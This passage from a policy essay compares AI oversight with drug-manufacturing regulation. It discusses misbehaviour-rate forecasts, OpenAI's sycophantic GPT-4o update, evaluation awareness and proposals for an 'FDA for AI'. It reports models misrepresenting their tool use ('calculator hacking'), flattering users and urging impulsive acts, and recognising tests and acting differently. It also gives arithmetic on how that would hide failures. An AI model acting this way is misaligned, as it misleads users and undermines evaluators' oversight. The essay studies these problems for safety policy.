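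For GPT-5.4 and two earlier models, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model.

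A drug company whose defect rate was 21 times its forecast would struggle to show that it understood its process well. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to remove. But even perfect forecasts would come from running the model many times, as a company might make trial batches. They wouldn't explain why the model misbehaves, so they would be less reliable for new kinds of use.

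One good reply is that understanding can follow regulation. According to the AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation that favours stricter rules for AI, drug companies were largely opaque before the FDA existed, and its requirements made them invest in research and documentation. But Gorsky's account of companies that made three batches and filed the results shows that regulation doesn't always have this effect.

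Regulators approve some drugs without anyone fully knowing how they act in the body. Clinical trials show that the drug works, and good manufacturing practice (GMP) ensures that later batches match the one in the trial. A frozen AI model can be copied exactly, so every copy would match the one tested. Regulators could therefore approve the model without an explanation of how it works, provided that its users and tasks resembled those in the trial. That is plausible for one narrow use but much less so for everything people do with ChatGPT.

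### Control over versions

A drug company decides when to change its own process, but a company that relies on a vendor's model may learn of a change only after it happens. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual release tests. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding, and experienced staff tried the model by hand. Safety tests checked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried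 the model.

The automated results generally looked good and users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the figures, and it released the update.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What customers were using |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update | The new model |
| 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives | The new model with different instructions |
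| 28–29 April | Restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours | The new or the old model, then the old one |

The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. A traceability table should reveal this kind of gap between requirements and tests.

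OpenAI initially suggested that the changes might together have caused the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes this helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings, among other figures, to judge the trial with users. It therefore relied on much the same measurement to guide training and to support the release, just as the tablet maker relied on one biased sensor to control production and to support the release of its tablets.

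A hospital that had tested ChatGPT for some task on 23 April would have used at least two untested configurations by the following Monday. It would have had little warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

Customers who don't run their own copy of an open model can protect themselves with a contract that requires the vendor to keep a dated version unchanged. A predetermined change control plan could help with later versions, but only if it included a test for sycophancy. Central control also has an advantage, because OpenAI could replace the faulty version everywhere in about a day, whereas a drug company would have to find and collect the bottles.

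Even when a customer fixes the model version, the system around it can still change. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt and in what people ask may account for some of this variation. The customer therefore also has to control the instructions, tools and memory, and keep monitoring after that.

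### A test that does not change the result

Process validation can assume that tablets do not change because they are being tested, even if factory staff behave better during an inspection. Recent AI models can often detect that they are being tested, so they could behave differently. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when the UK AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model recognised 80 percent of evaluations as evaluations, compared with 72 percent for the previous model.

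A clean result could be much less convincing if a model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise fails one time in 100. It will fail only one test in 500 on average, so it has a 55 percent chance of passing 299 tests without a failure, compared with 5 percent if it recognised none of them. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the problem.

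*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

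A model that recognises a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Looking too dangerous is the lesser problem for a certifier, since that error is more likely to delay a good model than to release a bad one. But the certifier can't assume that the next model's results will be wrong in the same direction.

The strongest reply is to build the tests from real use, as Williams and colleagues did. By one measure, their simulated conversations looked like normal use. When asked to tell tests from ordinary conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the sessions in each group of conventional tests.

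Agents are harder to test this way because they need files and services to work with, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the replies of the agent's tools. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier replies, and read-only access to some services. A second model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had these resources, compared with 11.6 percent when it did not. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

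The method still relies on old conversations, which contain few examples of what people will do with a new ability, and rare failures may not show up at all. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. If 500 million users each held one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week.

Outside auditors also lack the private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection from 2023 and 2024 instead, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts from the public collection are still accurate enough for an auditor to notice a large discrepancy in a developer's figures.

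### Controlling what nobody can measure

Drug regulators accept some products that are hard to measure. In its 2011 guidance, the FDA asked companies to pay special attention to operating limits and monitoring during production when they can't readily measure an attribute, such as microbial contamination or virus removal. It asked for the same attention when they can't characterise a product, or a material made partway through production, well enough to define its quality attributes.

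For example, companies make many biological drugs in living cells, which can carry viruses, and no test of the finished drug can prove that every particle is gone. So to test virus removal, a laboratory builds a small copy of each purification step, adds a large, known amount of virus, and measures how much remains. If an acid treatment leaves one particle in 10,000 and a fine filter leaves one in 100,000, the two together leave one in a billion. This holds only if the particles that survive the acid are no better than others at passing the filter, and if the small copy works like the factory equipment.

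An AI developer could test its own controls with known faults in much the same way.

| Stage | What to control | A test with a known fault | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources and filters | Add known dangerous documents and count how many pass the filter | Whether the model can work out the same information from harmless documents |
| Training | Reward signals, and how many things change at once | Train a copy with a faulty reward signal and see whether the release tests detect it | How other faults, or several changes together, affect behaviour |
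| Deployment | Tools, spending limits and approval of actions | Have a test agent attempt forbidden actions | Harm done through permitted actions |

Multiplying the failure rates of successive safeguards is riskier for AI than for virus removal. Two filters that each miss one dangerous document in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. If both use the same language model, they may miss the same documents, in which case the second filter would add almost nothing. Acid and filtration act on viruses in different ways, so the same particles are less likely to survive both.

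A bigger difficulty is that nobody understands well enough how data and training shape a model's behaviour. Removing more virus particles lowers the risk of infection, but removing 99 percent of the dangerous documents may not reduce a model's dangerous abilities by anything like 99 percent. Even with full access to its own training process, OpenAI could say only that the changes to GPT-4o "may have played a part" in combination. The maker of a poorly characterised biological drug can partly compensate for this kind of ignorance by leaving a successful process unchanged for years. OpenAI, however, made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training.

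The effects of deployment controls are better understood. An agent without access to a payment system can't make payments through it, whatever it learned in training. Conventional software enforces that limit, and engineers can validate it with the V model. The drug precedent therefore gives good support for certifying limits on what an agent can do, but much weaker support for certifying a general-purpose model's answers based on its training records, because a limit on payments doesn't make medical advice correct.

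### The debate about an FDA for AI

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, reports that the White House later appeared to soften its position.

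People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean the approval of new drugs, not GMP. Carpenter and Ezell describe approval as compulsory tests combined with a veto. Because the regulator can refuse a product, companies test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. For this to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product, know who is developing it, measure its risks and see that the tests take place.

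Carpenter and Ezell find that advanced AI fits these conditions poorly. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it's unclear when the result becomes a new product. Developers can also train models without telling anyone, although the largest training runs need data centres whose owners could report them. Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this proves approval is impossible, since better tests or changes in the industry could improve the fit. The FDA does not meet the ideal either. Companies promised 85 further studies of the drugs it approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those commitments five years later.

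Among the supporters, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release if independent tests find an unacceptable risk in one of his four areas. He likens AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, but takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. His company would probably find such rules easier to meet than a small competitor would, so the details need careful examination. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) goes further and favours evidence of both effectiveness and safety, so that regulators can weigh benefits against risks. It acknowledges that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition between drug companies. Requiring proof of benefit would also bring back the problem of intended use, because somebody would have to decide what a general-purpose model should be good at.

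Anthropic and OpenAI disagree on who should be able to veto a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal with one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator can't block a release. It also notes that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to function does not exist yet, and that much of the work would fall to policymakers.

Castro rejects the comparison with drugs, arguing that AI models are information products, closer to software or speech than to something people put into their bodies. He writes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often build a model in months. He also expects companies to compete for political favour, and points out that people could still download open models from abroad. He would prefer more funding for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests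 models in cooperation with developers.

The comparison with speech suits a chatbot that writes essays better than an agent that spends money or deletes files. Castro's point about time is stronger. If a review took a year, the developer might have a successor ready before the regulator approved the original. A review limited to Amodei's four risks should be much quicker than one of a whole aircraft, but nobody has yet shown how quick a thorough one could be.

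However, the government can intervene even without a formal process. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found the order so complex to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable was unavailable for weeks. There was no public standard for what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes approval before release but concedes that an FDA-like process has to rest on technical grounds and provide due process. He finds both lacking in the White House's approach.

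Oversight modelled on GMP would avoid some of Castro's objections. Inspectors could check whether a developer keeps its original test logs, investigates failures and gives somebody the power to hold a release, without approving each model or needing a complete list of what it can do. But such inspections mainly show whether a company follows sound procedures, and a company that does can still miss a fault that nobody tests for. For example, an inspector who visited OpenAI in April 2025 could have found every required test of GPT-4o complete and most of the results good.
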